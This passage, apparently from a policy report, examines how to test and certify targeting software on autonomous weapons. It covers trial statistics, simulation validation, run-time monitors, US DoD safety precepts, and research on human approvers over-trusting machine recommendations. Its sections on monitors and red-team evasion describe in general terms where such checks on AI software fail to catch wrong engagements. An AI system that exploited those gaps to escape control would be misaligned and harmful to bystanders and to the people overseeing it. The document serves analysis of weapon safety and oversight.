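Dividing three by the claimed error rate gives a good approximation of the number of error-free trials needed. "95 per cent confidence" means that software with an error rate exactly at the limit would pass by luck only one time in 20. Supporting the 1 per cent claim takes 299 trials with no errors, or 473 if the testers plan to allow one. They have to choose the plan beforehand, because continuing until the results look good makes a lucky pass more likely.

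Software that is well within the limit can also fail the test. A program with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without an error. To pass nine times out of ten, a program would need a true error rate of about one in 2,800. A smaller test would cost less, as programme managers may argue, but it would support only a weaker claim.

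Live firings can't provide these numbers. The Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile – Extended Range (AARGM-ER), a new US Navy missile for attacking air-defence radars, is a fair comparison for the one on the invented aircraft. The Pentagon's independent operational test office, DOT&E, reports six developmental firings between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, with performance discrepancies in each. Another test followed in October 2023. In fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, the programme attempted three more, and DOT&E judged one successful. Range safety staff terminated one of the other two missiles after release. FlightGlobal reports that DOT&E does not expect the main operational tests until after the missile reaches initial operational capability, planned for early fiscal year 2027.

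That makes ten firings in about five years. Even ten flawless firings would show only that the failure rate was below about 26 per cent. The published results also concern whether the missile performed as it should, so they don't give a rate of wrong engagements.

Most trials of target selection don't need a missile. The air force can fly the aircraft past radars with its weapons disabled and record what the software would have attacked, or replay recorded signals to the software in a laboratory. A few live firings can then check that the missile goes where the software sends it. These methods make 1,497 trials affordable, but they also make it easy to count the same trial many times.

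### Which trials count as independent?

The formula assumes that each trial gives the software a new chance to fail. If the engineers make 300 recordings by flying past one radar on one dry afternoon, the results mostly show how the software handles that radar in those conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise notes that repeating identical conditions reveals some of the system's variability, but not how it performs across all the conditions it could meet.

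Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number in each group and *r* is how strongly results within a group correlate. If the 300 recordings came from 30 flights with ten recordings each, and *r* were 0.5, they would count as about 300 ÷ 5.5, or 55, independent trials. With no errors, 55 trials support an upper limit of about 5 per cent on the error rate, not 1 per cent. The engineers would have to estimate *r* from earlier tests, because a test with no errors gives almost no information about it.

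Trials also have to be independent of the training data. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a 2024 briefing by Mutuel, lists the independence of training and testing models among the safety concerns at the US Army's aviation and missile command. To address this, the Department of Defense's manual calls for dividing the data into four sets. Developers use one to train the software and another to tune it, and share a third with the testers. The testers withhold the fourth from the developers. It shares no examples with the other sets and includes unfamiliar ones to show how the software performs when conditions change.

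The hidden set loses value with use, because developers learn something about its contents each time testers report a failure and rerun the same set on the changed software. According to the manual, the set will grow over time, which helps if the new examples come from new places. The manual's procedures focus on software that learns from labelled examples. They exclude reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) and generative AI until test methods for them mature.

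Independence also matters after testing. A thousand attacks with a 1 per cent error rate produce about ten wrong engagements if the errors are independent. If every drone has the same software and the errors come from one unusual condition, the force may have no wrong engagements for months and then hundreds in a day. Both patterns can have the same average rate, so a safety case that gives only the average omits the risk of many errors at once, which a commander would want to know.

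### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Even perfectly independent trials measure the error rate only for the mix of conditions tested. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and the adversary's actions among the conditions that can vary, and estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations. For example, ten factors with ten settings each produce ten billion combinations.

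Testers could estimate an average without trying every combination if they could test a random sample, as opinion pollsters do when they draw names from a list of voters. But there is no list of future battles to draw from.

Suppose 0.1 per cent of the radar-hunting aircraft's attacks are wrong in ordinary conditions, but 10 per cent are wrong when the enemy broadcasts copies of its radar signals from protected buildings. If the copies are present in 1 per cent of test attacks, the overall error rate is just under 0.2 per cent, and the aircraft meets the one-in-500 limit. If the enemy then uses them in half of all attacks, the rate rises to about 5 per cent, even though the software hasn't changed and the test result was correct for the conditions tested.

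An enemy who learns what fools the aircraft will use it more often, so the rate of wrong engagements in past trials is no longer a reliable guide to the rate in future attacks. More trials with the old mix of situations would only make the estimate of the old rate more precise.

A better approach is to report a separate rate for each important condition and rely on the worst rate, unless someone can show that the enemy cannot create the condition that produced it. Testing five conditions to the one-in-500 limit would take 7,485 error-free trials, and this approach protects only against conditions that somebody thought to test.

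Red teams, who play the enemy, help to find other weaknesses. The Department of Defense's manual requires live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems to include evasion (deceiving the software) and data poisoning (tampering with the data behind it). If a red team fools the aircraft in 30 of 40 attempts, it has shown that a weakness exists, and the hours it spent finding that weakness give a rough idea of how soon an enemy might find it. The result doesn't mean that 75 per cent of attacks in a war will be wrong, because the team chose the attempts.

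The manual also names combinatorial testing, which systematically covers interactions between conditions. For example, 12 factors with three settings each have 531,441 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of settings. This is an efficient way to find errors that occur only when two conditions are combined, such as rain and a low sun. Like red-team results, these tests find faults but don't measure how often they will occur, so testers need a separate, representative sample to estimate the rate.

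Ranges don't always have the equipment for realistic deception. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its report on fiscal year 2025, calls for enough movable replicas of enemy systems, with the coatings, camouflage and decoys that their operators typically use. A range can also never include the people whose presence would make an attack wrong. Testers can park an empty bus beside a radar, but they have to use dummies or simulation for the passengers.

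### What can a simulation show?

Simulation is the obvious way to get thousands of trials. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible", so simulation has to extend it. The office also wants testers to check simulations continually and compare the simulated predictions with results from physical tests.

The most successful American example is the Joint Simulation Environment, which was used to test a crewed aircraft, the F-35 fighter. Testers could put the F-35 against dense air defences that they could not reproduce in the open air, and DOT&E considered the simulator critical to testing the aircraft adequately. A simulator can also repeat a dangerous situation many times with one detail changed, and include a school next to the target without endangering anyone.

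Validating a simulation means showing that it represents the real world well enough for a particular use. For the radar-hunting aircraft, the testers could proceed as follows:

1. Decide what the simulation is for, such as estimating wrong selections near civil radars, and how large an error would matter.
2. Run the aircraft's actual software in the simulation and predict the results of flights that nobody has made yet.
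3. Make those flights and compare the results with the predictions, including how much they vary and which radars the software gets wrong.
4. Repeat the comparison in places and weather that the engineers didn't use to adjust the simulation.

The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends several of these steps, including using the real software where practical and comparing the spread of results as well as the average. It also states a preference for independent, government-owned simulations, which keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. An official then accredits the simulation, or accepts it for a stated purpose. The purpose matters because a simulation that predicts fuel consumption well may be useless for predicting mistaken identity.

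Passing these checks still leaves what the guidebook calls the "reality gap". A simulated camera may produce cleaner edges than a real one, and recognition software can come to depend on them. Even with perfect images, the simulation contains only what its builders put in. If they never thought to include weather radars, the system won't attack one even in a million simulated runs.

A large number of simulated runs can also be misleading. Suppose the software makes no errors in 100,000 independent simulated attacks or in the 40 live trials used to check the simulation. The simulated results support an error rate below 0.003 per cent inside the simulation, while the live trials alone support only a rate below about 7 per cent. The claim that the real rate is nearer the lower figure depends entirely on the argument that the simulation is realistic. That argument may be good, especially if the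 simulation correctly predicted some failures, but more simulated runs can't strengthen it.

Simulating the enemy is even harder. DOT&E reports that peer adversaries are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated, high-fidelity models, and that the intelligence community had validated only two threat models for operational tests of recent shipboard electronic-warfare programmes. It also wants investment in a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems.

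Even a model of one's own aircraft can become outdated. DOT&E's *F-35* assessment calls it "unacceptable" that the programme had contracted for only one delivery of the simulated aircraft after the next year's software release. An error rate measured in a simulator running last year's software applies to the aircraft as it was last year.

### Who checks the numbers?

Testing at this scale needs statisticians and software specialists who don't depend on the programme's success. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports that Hegseth cut the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, by more than half in May 2025, and that 99 programmes were dropped from its oversight list because of cuts. POGO, the watchdog group that published the analysis, opposes the cuts, but DOT&E itself plans to study how recent reductions in the test workforce have affected its expertise. DOT&E also says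 that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires skills in software integration and data analytics.

*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) also found problems in the Pentagon's test policies, which they judged "not fully consistent" with leading practices. GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers in acquisition strategies and testing repeatedly with digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of a system. The Pentagon accepted seven in full and five in part, and rejected one.

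Outsiders also have reason to worry about access to the results. POGO has reported that the Pentagon, citing operational security, removed links to DOT&E's annual reports, although the reports were still online at the time. Some secrecy about targeting software is justified, but a ministry could publish the number of trials, the pass mark and whether the testers were independent without revealing which disguises work. The lawyers and the person who owns the main safety claim need to see the full results.

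### What rate is tolerable?

No statistical method can choose the limit. Under the Department of Defense's manual, the required performance should come from each programme's own requirements, so someone in the programme has to decide how many wrong engagements are too many. Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, report that defining acceptable risk remains a challenge in civilian engineering too. They also ask whether a billion-mile test drive would be necessary, or even sufficient, to show that a highly automated car is safe.

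If an air force accepts a risk of one crash in 50,000 sorties, it could set the same limit for wrong engagements. In the earlier example, that would mean one wrong target in 5,000 attacks, which would take about 15,000 error-free trials to demonstrate. Using the same limit would be consistent, since a bystander's death is equally serious whether a crash or a wrong engagement causes it. But peacetime crash limits are set in a society that can ground the aircraft, and in a war, grounding it also leads to deaths.

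A comparison with trained crews is more natural, and the Department of Defense's guidebook recommends using human proficiency standards as a baseline. It cautions that relevant standards may not exist and that some need expert interpretation. It lists no tools for making the comparison because they are still in development. Crews pass exams and exercises, but these don't necessarily measure their rate of wrong attacks.

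Combat records are a poor way to measure the rate of wrong engagements. Patriot's 18 per cent rate of firing at friendly aircraft comes from only 11 engagements, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. That interval assumes that the engagements were independent, but a precaution taken after the first loss contributed to the second. The rate also reflects crews and automation together, so it can't serve as a baseline for human performance.

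A controlled comparison of crews and software, such as the one proposed earlier with filmed approaches to ammunition trucks, could provide a baseline. The closer the two error rates are, the more decisions it needs. If crews attack wrongly in 5 per cent of cases and the software in 1 per cent, about 280 independent decisions from each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the crews' rate is 2 per cent and the software's is still 1 per cent, each group would need to make about 2,300. Few air forces can spare experienced crews for that many hours, though showing both groups the same films may reduce the number of decisions needed.

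Having a lower rate of wrong engagements than the crews shouldn't be enough by itself. A tired crew with a bad video link sets a low standard, and the air force might be able to fix the link. If the real alternative is not attacking at all, the software adds risk to everyone in the area, and the official has to justify that risk by the military benefit.

The people at risk have no part in setting the limit. Mutuel includes noncombatants among the example stakeholders whose losses an Army safety analysis should consider, alongside commanders, aircrew and maintenance staff. That at least requires someone taking part in the analysis to state what noncombatants stand to lose. That person could reasonably ask how many wrong engagements the operation is likely to cause, since a rate that looks small can still mean a large number.

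If one engagement in 500 is wrong, an air force that makes 40 attacks has about an 8 per cent chance of at least one wrong engagement. A force that launches 5,000 cheap drones with the same error rate should expect about ten. The official could therefore limit the total number of attacks as well as the error rate, and decide in advance what result would stop the operation. If the true rate is one in 500, two or more wrong engagements in 40 attacks would happen in only about one in 340 such operations. After the second one, the air force should assume that its estimate was wrong and stop. It can do this only if someone checks what each missile hit as the operation proceeds.

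## Can operating limits and human approval fill the gap?

An air force that can't measure how often its software will attack the wrong target in a war, but wants to use it anyway, usually limits where, when and how often the weapon may fire, or has a person approve each attack. Both measures can prevent a great deal of harm, but they are weakest when the software mistakes a civilian object for a target and the available information supports the mistake.

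### Limits on area, time and number

Suppose the drone that hunts ammunition trucks is watching a road that 60 civilian vehicles use every hour, and its software wrongly nominates one civilian vehicle in 1,000. In two hours it will examine about 120 civilian vehicles, so the chance of at least one wrong nomination is about 11 per cent. In 20 minutes it will examine about 20, and the chance falls to 2 per cent. The shorter time limit reduces the risk without making the software more accurate, but it also gives the drone less opportunity to find the ammunition truck.

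A short period also gives the intelligence behind the attack less time to go out of date. A cap on the number of attacks helps most when every drone has the same flaw. If only three drones may attack before someone inspects the results, a flaw that makes them all attack ambulances can destroy at most three ambulances.

A drone can enforce limits on time, position and number of missiles with a clock, a navigation receiver and a counter. To enforce a limit on the type of target, it usually has only its recognition software. The limit "attack only ammunition trucks" therefore assumes that the software can recognize ammunition trucks, which is the claim that needs evidence. A commander can make this kind of claim easier to support by choosing targets that are easier to recognize, such as warships instead of pickups.

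Civil regulators also rely on operating limits. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes European plans to certify a drone together with its specific operation, because limits on height, speed and location can greatly change the risk. An armed drone needs to stay within such limits even when its mission software goes wrong, and a run-time monitor is meant to ensure that it does.

### How a run-time monitor works

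A run-time monitor is a simpler, trusted function that checks a complex one and overrides it when it crosses a set limit. The main published design for aircraft is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM. It is meant for functions that developers haven't assured by the usual aviation methods, including machine learning.

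Suppose the radar-hunting aircraft from the earlier example is flying towards the edge of its search area. Under F3269, the following should happen:

1. The search software (the "complex function") plans the route and steers the aircraft.
2. An input manager checks the incoming data. It might compare the satellite position with one calculated from the aircraft's speed and heading.
3. A safety monitor continually checks whether the aircraft has passed a trigger threshold, which lies some distance inside the real boundary.
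4. When the aircraft passes the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function, such as a simple autopilot that turns back towards the centre.
5. A switch disconnects the search software from the controls and connects the recovery function. Only one of them may steer at any moment.
6. Once the aircraft is back inside the threshold, the monitor may return control to the search software.

If the aircraft can't get back inside the threshold, the recovery function can keep it flying between the threshold and the boundary. The arrangement has failed if the aircraft crosses the boundary.

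The distance between the two lines depends on how quickly the aircraft can turn. At 150 metres per second in a 45-degree bank, its turning radius is about 2.3 kilometres (150² ÷ 9.8). If the system takes two seconds to react, the aircraft covers another 300 metres before it starts to turn. The threshold therefore has to be at least 2.6 kilometres inside the boundary. With a 3-kilometre strip along each side, the 30-by-40-kilometre area shrinks by about a third, to 24 by 34 kilometres. Engineers could recover some of the lost area with a threshold that depends on the aircraft's course, since an aircraft flying parallel to the boundary needs less room. ASTM allows this but warns that changing limits may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

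Run-time assurance has a good record in flight. US Air Force F-16s carry a system that takes control when a crash into the ground is imminent, pulls the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. ASTM treats the pilot as the untrusted function in such systems, since a licensed pilot may still be disoriented or unconscious. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) reports "compelling evidence" that run-time assurance works well in aviation.

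Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that a monitor of this kind can watch the behaviour of the whole aircraft without needing to check how the search software reaches its decisions. The limits it can enforce include duration, altitude, speed and area.

A weapon needs one more boundary, because an aircraft can stay inside its permitted area and fire a missile out of it. The monitor would have to check the planned point of impact before allowing a release. This check may not be enough for a missile that looks for another signal when its target stops transmitting.

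### Why a monitor can't confirm that a target is lawful

Nagarajan and colleagues say that wherever the complex function operates, the designers need a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the larger system safe. Where either is missing, the designers have to develop it or forbid operation there.

For an attack, the obvious recovery function is to hold fire. This is simple to build, but it might leave a platoon under bombardment in danger. After release, recovery is possible only if the missile can turn away or destroy itself. Detecting the mistake is even harder, as the table shows.

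| Rule | Independent information the monitor could use | Example of a wrong engagement it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the area | Satellite and inertial navigation | An attack on a bus inside the area |
| Stop at 4 a.m. | A clock | The same attack at 3.59 |
| Fire no more than two missiles | A counter on the release circuit | A first missile that hits a farmer |
| Keep away from listed hospitals | Stored coordinates | An attack on a clinic that opened last week |
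| Do not attack in poor light | A light sensor | A mistake in bright sunshine |
| Attack only trucks carrying ammunition | Usually none | An attack on a truck loaded with melons |

To catch the last mistake, the monitor would have to establish what is on the truck, the same problem the engineers gave the recognition software. A few simple rules won't solve it. A second neural network might, but the engineers would then have to show that it was trustworthy. Fenn and colleagues describe this circularity in a related design for self-driving cars, where checking perception results can require perception that engineers have already assured.

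They also point out that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves built with machine learning. Inputs that look familiar but that the software misclassifies are even harder to guard against, because the people who specified the monitor didn't know about them. The software's confidence score doesn't solve the problem either, since it can be high when the label is wrong.

This affects how much certification credit a monitor can receive. Civil aviation grades software from A, the most demanding level, to E. With a level A monitor, developers may assure the complex function to level C. But Fenn and colleagues explain that the monitor must then correctly detect every failure of that function in all operating conditions, and they doubt this is feasible for AI.

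A second, independent source of information would let a monitor block attacks when the two sources disagree. A friendly vehicle could carry a transponder, a soldier on a hillside could watch the fighters load the shells, or the radar-hunting aircraft could use a camera to look for missile launchers beside the radar. The engineers would need to show that the second source doesn't fail whenever the first one does. The monitor still couldn't confirm that an attack was lawful, because that also depends on the expected harm to civilians and the military advantage.

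Designers can also put monitors at several levels. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a nested design with one monitor for stability, others for guidance and waypoints, and one for how the mission planner allocates tasks. It notes that a human supervisor may be able to turn a monitor off or change its sensitivity. A commander short of time may well want a wider boundary, so a safety case that relies on a monitor should name the people who may adjust it or turn it off and require a record each time they do.

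### The American weapon precepts

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives the most specific public advice on controlling weapons on uncrewed systems. Its precepts are recommendations, and a project may depart from them if it documents its engineering reasons and the official who accepts the risk reviews the decision. The table covers the precepts most relevant to weapons. "OSP" stands for operational safety precept and "DSP" for design safety precept.

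| Precept | Recommendation | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| OSP-4 | Load and energise weapons as late as possible | Injuries to people working near a live weapon |
| OSP-8 | Fire only with a person's consent, or with authorised software's consent under criteria that the operator set or verified | Software setting its own conditions for firing |
| OSP-10, DSP-8 | Provide an abort function that puts the system in a safe state | An attack that continues after someone notices a mistake |
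| DSP-4 | Require at least two independent, validated messages in the right order before firing | Firing because of a short circuit or an accidental command |
| DSP-5 | Build in directions and zones where the weapon cannot fire | Hitting the platform itself or another friendly system |
| DSP-6 | Minimise the potential for firing on friendly or unintended targets | Wrong engagements |
| DSP-11 | Move to a preset safe state after a serious failure, such as unexpected loss of the link | An armed vehicle carrying on out of control |
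| DSP-14 | Let autonomy engage only targets that an authorised person has predefined | Software adding targets of its own |

Engineers can test DSP-4 by sending each message alone, or by sending the messages in the wrong order or with errors. DSP-6 addresses the right hazard, but most of its detailed advice is about people validating the target. When no operator is watching, it calls for design features that prevent firing on an unintended target group, but it doesn't explain how those features would identify such a group.

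DSP-14 is also looser than it first appears, because it lets a person predefine a group of targets. "Pickups carrying ammunition in this square" is arguably such a group, so an operator could approve it without ever seeing the pickup that the drone attacks.

The precepts don't fit together perfectly, so a project team could quote the guide in support of quite different designs. Under DSP-4, the messages to arm and to fire shouldn't both come from the launching platform. Taken literally, this rules out a drone that decides to fire after losing all contact with its base. An example under another precept keeps AI away from the control for firing altogether. Yet OSP-8 and DSP-14 leave room for software to fire within limits people have set, provided the weapon meets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy.

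The notes to DSP-14 recommend that an operator's approval of a target should expire, which is the most useful idea for handling link loss. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 72 seconds to reach a truck 2 kilometres away. If the approval lasts 90 seconds, the drone can finish the attack even if its link is jammed, but it can't circle for ten minutes and then strike. A truck moving at 40 km/h covers a kilometre in that time, so the drone still has to follow the right truck.

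"Safe state" also needs to be defined for each mission. The guide's glossary defines it as a state in which the system can do no harm to people or other entities, but elsewhere the guide treats "weapons armed" as a safe state during an attack, "except to the enemy". Bystanders near the target could reasonably object to the second definition, because the weapons could harm them too.

The guide uses the term "deterministic checkpoint" for both human review and run-time monitors, meaning a point at which a person or trusted software can check the planned action and stop it. The two are not interchangeable. A monitor can check a boundary thousands of times without the lapses in attention that people are prone to, but a person might notice signs that the men around the truck are civilians, such as that they are unloading melons.

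### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Experiments on automated advice give reason for concern, though none reproduces a real targeting cell. The closest match is *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In two experiments, participants tried to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation with uncertain visual information, then received a robot's opinion. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, even though its disagreement was random.

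A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and people trusted the most humanlike virtual robot only modestly more than the least humanlike one. Making the interface look more like a machine is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

These participants were not making real decisions to kill, and soldiers may behave differently. Kahn (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with a demographically similar sample of the public from several countries. Both groups identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer, so Kahn could measure both over-reliance on an algorithm and unjustified distrust of one. The findings are limited, but Kahn takes them to suggest that military education and experience with AI can matter. If so, an air force has to test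 its own approvers rather than simply apply results from the public to them.

There is some evidence that people don't simply defer to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants with a robot adviser often questioned its moral understanding. None mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. But people may not notice, or admit, how much a machine has influenced them. The advice was also about moral choices, and someone who would never let a computer decide how many deaths are acceptable might still believe it when it labels a blurred shape as a rocket launcher.

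Bad advice can also have a lasting effect. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three non-military experiments in which people relied too heavily on a biased AI system's recommendations. In the third, people who had worked with the AI kept making the same kind of error as the AI when they later worked without it, and they extended the bias to ambiguous cases. An officer who has spent months approving one program's nominations may therefore be a poor independent check on it.

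### How much risk does an approver remove?

Suppose 1 per cent of the software's nominations are wrong, and an approver catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 0.1 per cent of nominations are wrong and still go ahead:

1% × 10% = 0.1%

This calculation assumes that the approver is equally likely to catch every mistake. Now suppose half the mistakes also mislead the approver, perhaps because the truck really does look like a rocket launcher from that angle. The approver catches 90 per cent of the ordinary mistakes but only 20 per cent of the misleading ones:

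- Ordinary mistakes: 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%
- Misleading mistakes: 0.5% × 80% = 0.40%
- Total: 0.45%

The first result is well within the earlier limit of one wrong engagement in 500, or 0.2 per cent, but the second is more than twice that limit.

Adding a second approver who sees the same picture would cut the total only from 0.45 to about 0.33 per cent, assuming both approvers have the same catch rates and their misses are otherwise independent. Giving the first approver better information could do more. If a second camera angle raised the catch rate for misleading mistakes from 20 to 50 per cent, the total would fall to 0.30 per cent without a second approver.

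Approval also can't correct enough of the software's errors when targets are very rare. In the earlier example, with ten ammunition trucks among 1,000 vehicles, the software made an average of 9.5 correct and 9.9 false nominations. An approver who caught 90 per cent of the false ones would let through about one, so roughly 9 per cent of attacks would be wrong. With the mixed catch rates, about 4.5 would get through, and 32 per cent of attacks would be wrong. Both percentages assume the approver accepts every correct nomination.

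The catch rates here are invented, and a real safety case would need measured ones. Testers could measure them by planting known mistakes among the nominations in an exercise. If approvers caught 90 of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 82 to 95 per cent. But planting many mistakes in a short exercise may make approvers unusually suspicious. At the real rate of one in 100, they would have to review about 10,000 nominations to see 100 mistakes.

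### What an approver needs

Most obviously, an approver needs enough time to check each nomination. If a proper check takes 90 seconds, one person can make at most 40 an hour, without breaks. If the software sends 120 nominations an hour, the approver has 30 seconds for each and will have to skip part of the check. The force can add approvers or slow the software down. It should also treat no answer as a refusal, so that a backlog delays attacks instead of letting them proceed without approval.

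The workload includes everything else the approver has to do. Someone who is also flying the drone, answering the radio and watching for enemy aircraft doesn't really have 90 seconds, even if the procedure allows for them.

Independent information matters even more. An approver who sees only the drone's video, with a red box around the truck and the word "target", is mostly checking whether the label looks plausible. To be useful, an approver needs to be able to look from another angle, see what the truck did earlier or call someone nearby. Having approvers record what they think the object is before they see the software's label may also help. The experiment with the random robot suggests that this won't stop people from changing their minds, but the records would show how often they do.

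Approvers also need real authority to refuse, which can be hard to maintain when the software is usually right. If 990 of 1,000 nominations are correct and an approver judges both correct and wrong ones accurately 90 per cent of the time, the approver will refuse nine of the ten wrong nominations but also 99 of the correct ones. Only one refusal in 12 is then justified. A commander who looks at those figures may well tell the approver to trust the software, and an approver who wants to be right as often as possible would agree, but this would remove the safeguard.

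The commander may have a good reason, because some of the 99 spared trucks will go on to deliver shells. Someone senior should decide before the operation whether preventing nine wrong attacks is worth losing 99 correct ones. Otherwise, each approver will have to decide alone what risk is acceptable, under pressure to approve. Better information would let approvers refuse the wrong nominations without refusing so many correct ones.

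### Would certification be better than control?

In her Technology and Society essay, M.L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former fighter pilot, says she thinks the debate puts too much faith in the human operator. She calls "meaningful human control" ill-defined. It could mean that someone launches the weapon from 4,000 miles away, or that someone watches it until impact and can call it off. In the second case, time pressure makes mistakes likely, as the Black Hawk and Patriot losses show.

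She proposes "meaningful human certification" at two levels. At the strategic level, people decide in advance whether a target is legitimate and under what conditions a force may attack it. At the design level, the weapon has to pass her test of being significantly better than people. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

She thinks a Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard when the target is a mapped bridge. Analysts and lawyers spend days studying the target, while a pilot who flies there has a few stressful moments to change anything. She suggests that a weapon might one day detect a child in the last seconds and divert itself. If a certified weapon did make fewer mistakes, she believes commanders would be obliged to use it.

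Cummings's argument is strong for fixed targets, where most of the useful judgement comes before launch. For moving targets, it depends on a certificate that nobody knows how to issue. She accepted this in 2019, when she wrote that engineers couldn't predict when recognition software would make a mistake, and that human control remained critical for the time being. Recognition has improved since then, but measuring its error rate against an enemy remains a problem.

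### Is human judgement required whatever the error rate?

Some lawyers and campaigners would reject her conclusion even if the certificate existed. They argue that the law assigns the duties in an attack to people. The main precautions in Additional Protocol I apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must do everything feasible to verify the target and must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage can change within minutes, so a certificate issued years earlier can't replace their judgment.

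Cummings can answer that people do decide, at the strategic level. This is convincing for a bridge, but in the case of the farmer's pickup, people decided only to attack vehicles of a certain kind, and nobody verified that particular one. Lawyers disagree about whether people must decide to attack each individual object, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require them to.

The moral argument is that killing someone is wrong unless a person has considered that death and can answer for it, and that using a machine to select people as targets fails to treat them as human beings. A lower error rate doesn't answer this objection, because it applies even when the target is a correctly identified enemy soldier. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly makes no exception for accurate weapons.

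The usual response is that artillery has long killed people whom no gunner saw, and that the victims of avoidable mistakes have a moral claim too. If the certified weapon would kill five bystanders and the human crew would kill ten, insisting on the crew means five more bystanders die. Defenders of human judgement can reply that the gunner at least chose the place and the moment. But an approver who has three seconds and the software's picture hasn't meaningfully considered anyone's death, so the defenders' argument supports human approval only when the approver has the time and information to exercise judgement.

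Hepworth and colleagues take a third position, preferring human command to close control. They note that the UN's group of experts now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase could cover Cummings's planners or an approver watching each truck, depending on who decides what the context requires.

For now, the two positions lead to much the same practice for moving targets, because Cummings would also keep people in control until a weapon passed her test. If a weapon did pass, a government that accepted her view could base its safety case on the error rate. A government that accepted the moral view would also have to claim that a named person with enough time and information had judged each target before the attack, and to keep records that could prove this claim false.

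## When does a change make the approval invalid?

Every error rate in a safety case applies only to one version of the software and one set of conditions. A supplier may replace the software within weeks, and an enemy can change the conditions overnight. The aircraft's type certificate usually remains valid after either change, because it is based on evidence about the wing, the engine and the flight controls.

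Airworthiness rules have their own test for design changes. Under Australia's DASR 21, which follows the European civil rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Any other change is major. A new recognition model that does not alter the flight controls would probably count as minor, because the list is about airworthiness, although "operational characteristics" could be stretched to include the choice of target.

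Separating mission software from flight software, as on Protector, makes this easier to show. Typically, the mission software can request only certain things, such as a heading, height or speed, and the flight software rejects any request that would overstress the wing or stall the aircraft. Engineers test the flight software once against every kind of request, including invalid ones. The results don't depend on why a request is made, so when the mission software changes, engineers mainly have to show that the new version uses the same channel and stays within its share of memory and processing time.

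### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force has organised a programme around this separation. Its first two Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters, are Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. The US Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes the aircraft and their mission autonomy software as "distinct efforts". Two other companies, RTX Collins and Shield AI, supply the software. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, they build it to a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture.

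Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports from an Air Force presentation that the airframe makers are still responsible for integrating the software. But the Air Force wants to be able to install the best algorithms quickly on any aircraft that meets the standard, whoever wrote them.

The weapons tests began with an inert missile. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said in February 2026 that the tests were meant to check "structural performance, flight characteristics and safe separation" (FlightGlobal, *USAF begins weapons integration on Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototype*, 2026). Engineers then checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely. In July, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target",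 which existed only as data. An Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert (Stassis, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). In November, a YFQ-42 launched the same type of missile from its internal bay (Airforce Technology, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

The Air Force's statement on the July firing, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), says a human operator commands the aircraft throughout and alone decides whether to release a weapon. It also quotes a general saying the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both can be true if the operator gives the order and software does the rest. *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (New Atlas, 2026) describes the firing that way and adds that Anduril's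 own Lattice software found the target and computed the intercept. If so, the firing is weak evidence about how the same aircraft would perform with Shield AI's software.

It is unclear which approvals the Air Force required before the firings. The Air Force describes checks of handling, data links and release, which are the kind that support platform and weapons clearances. A test against a digital target can't show whether the software can tell a bomber from an airliner.

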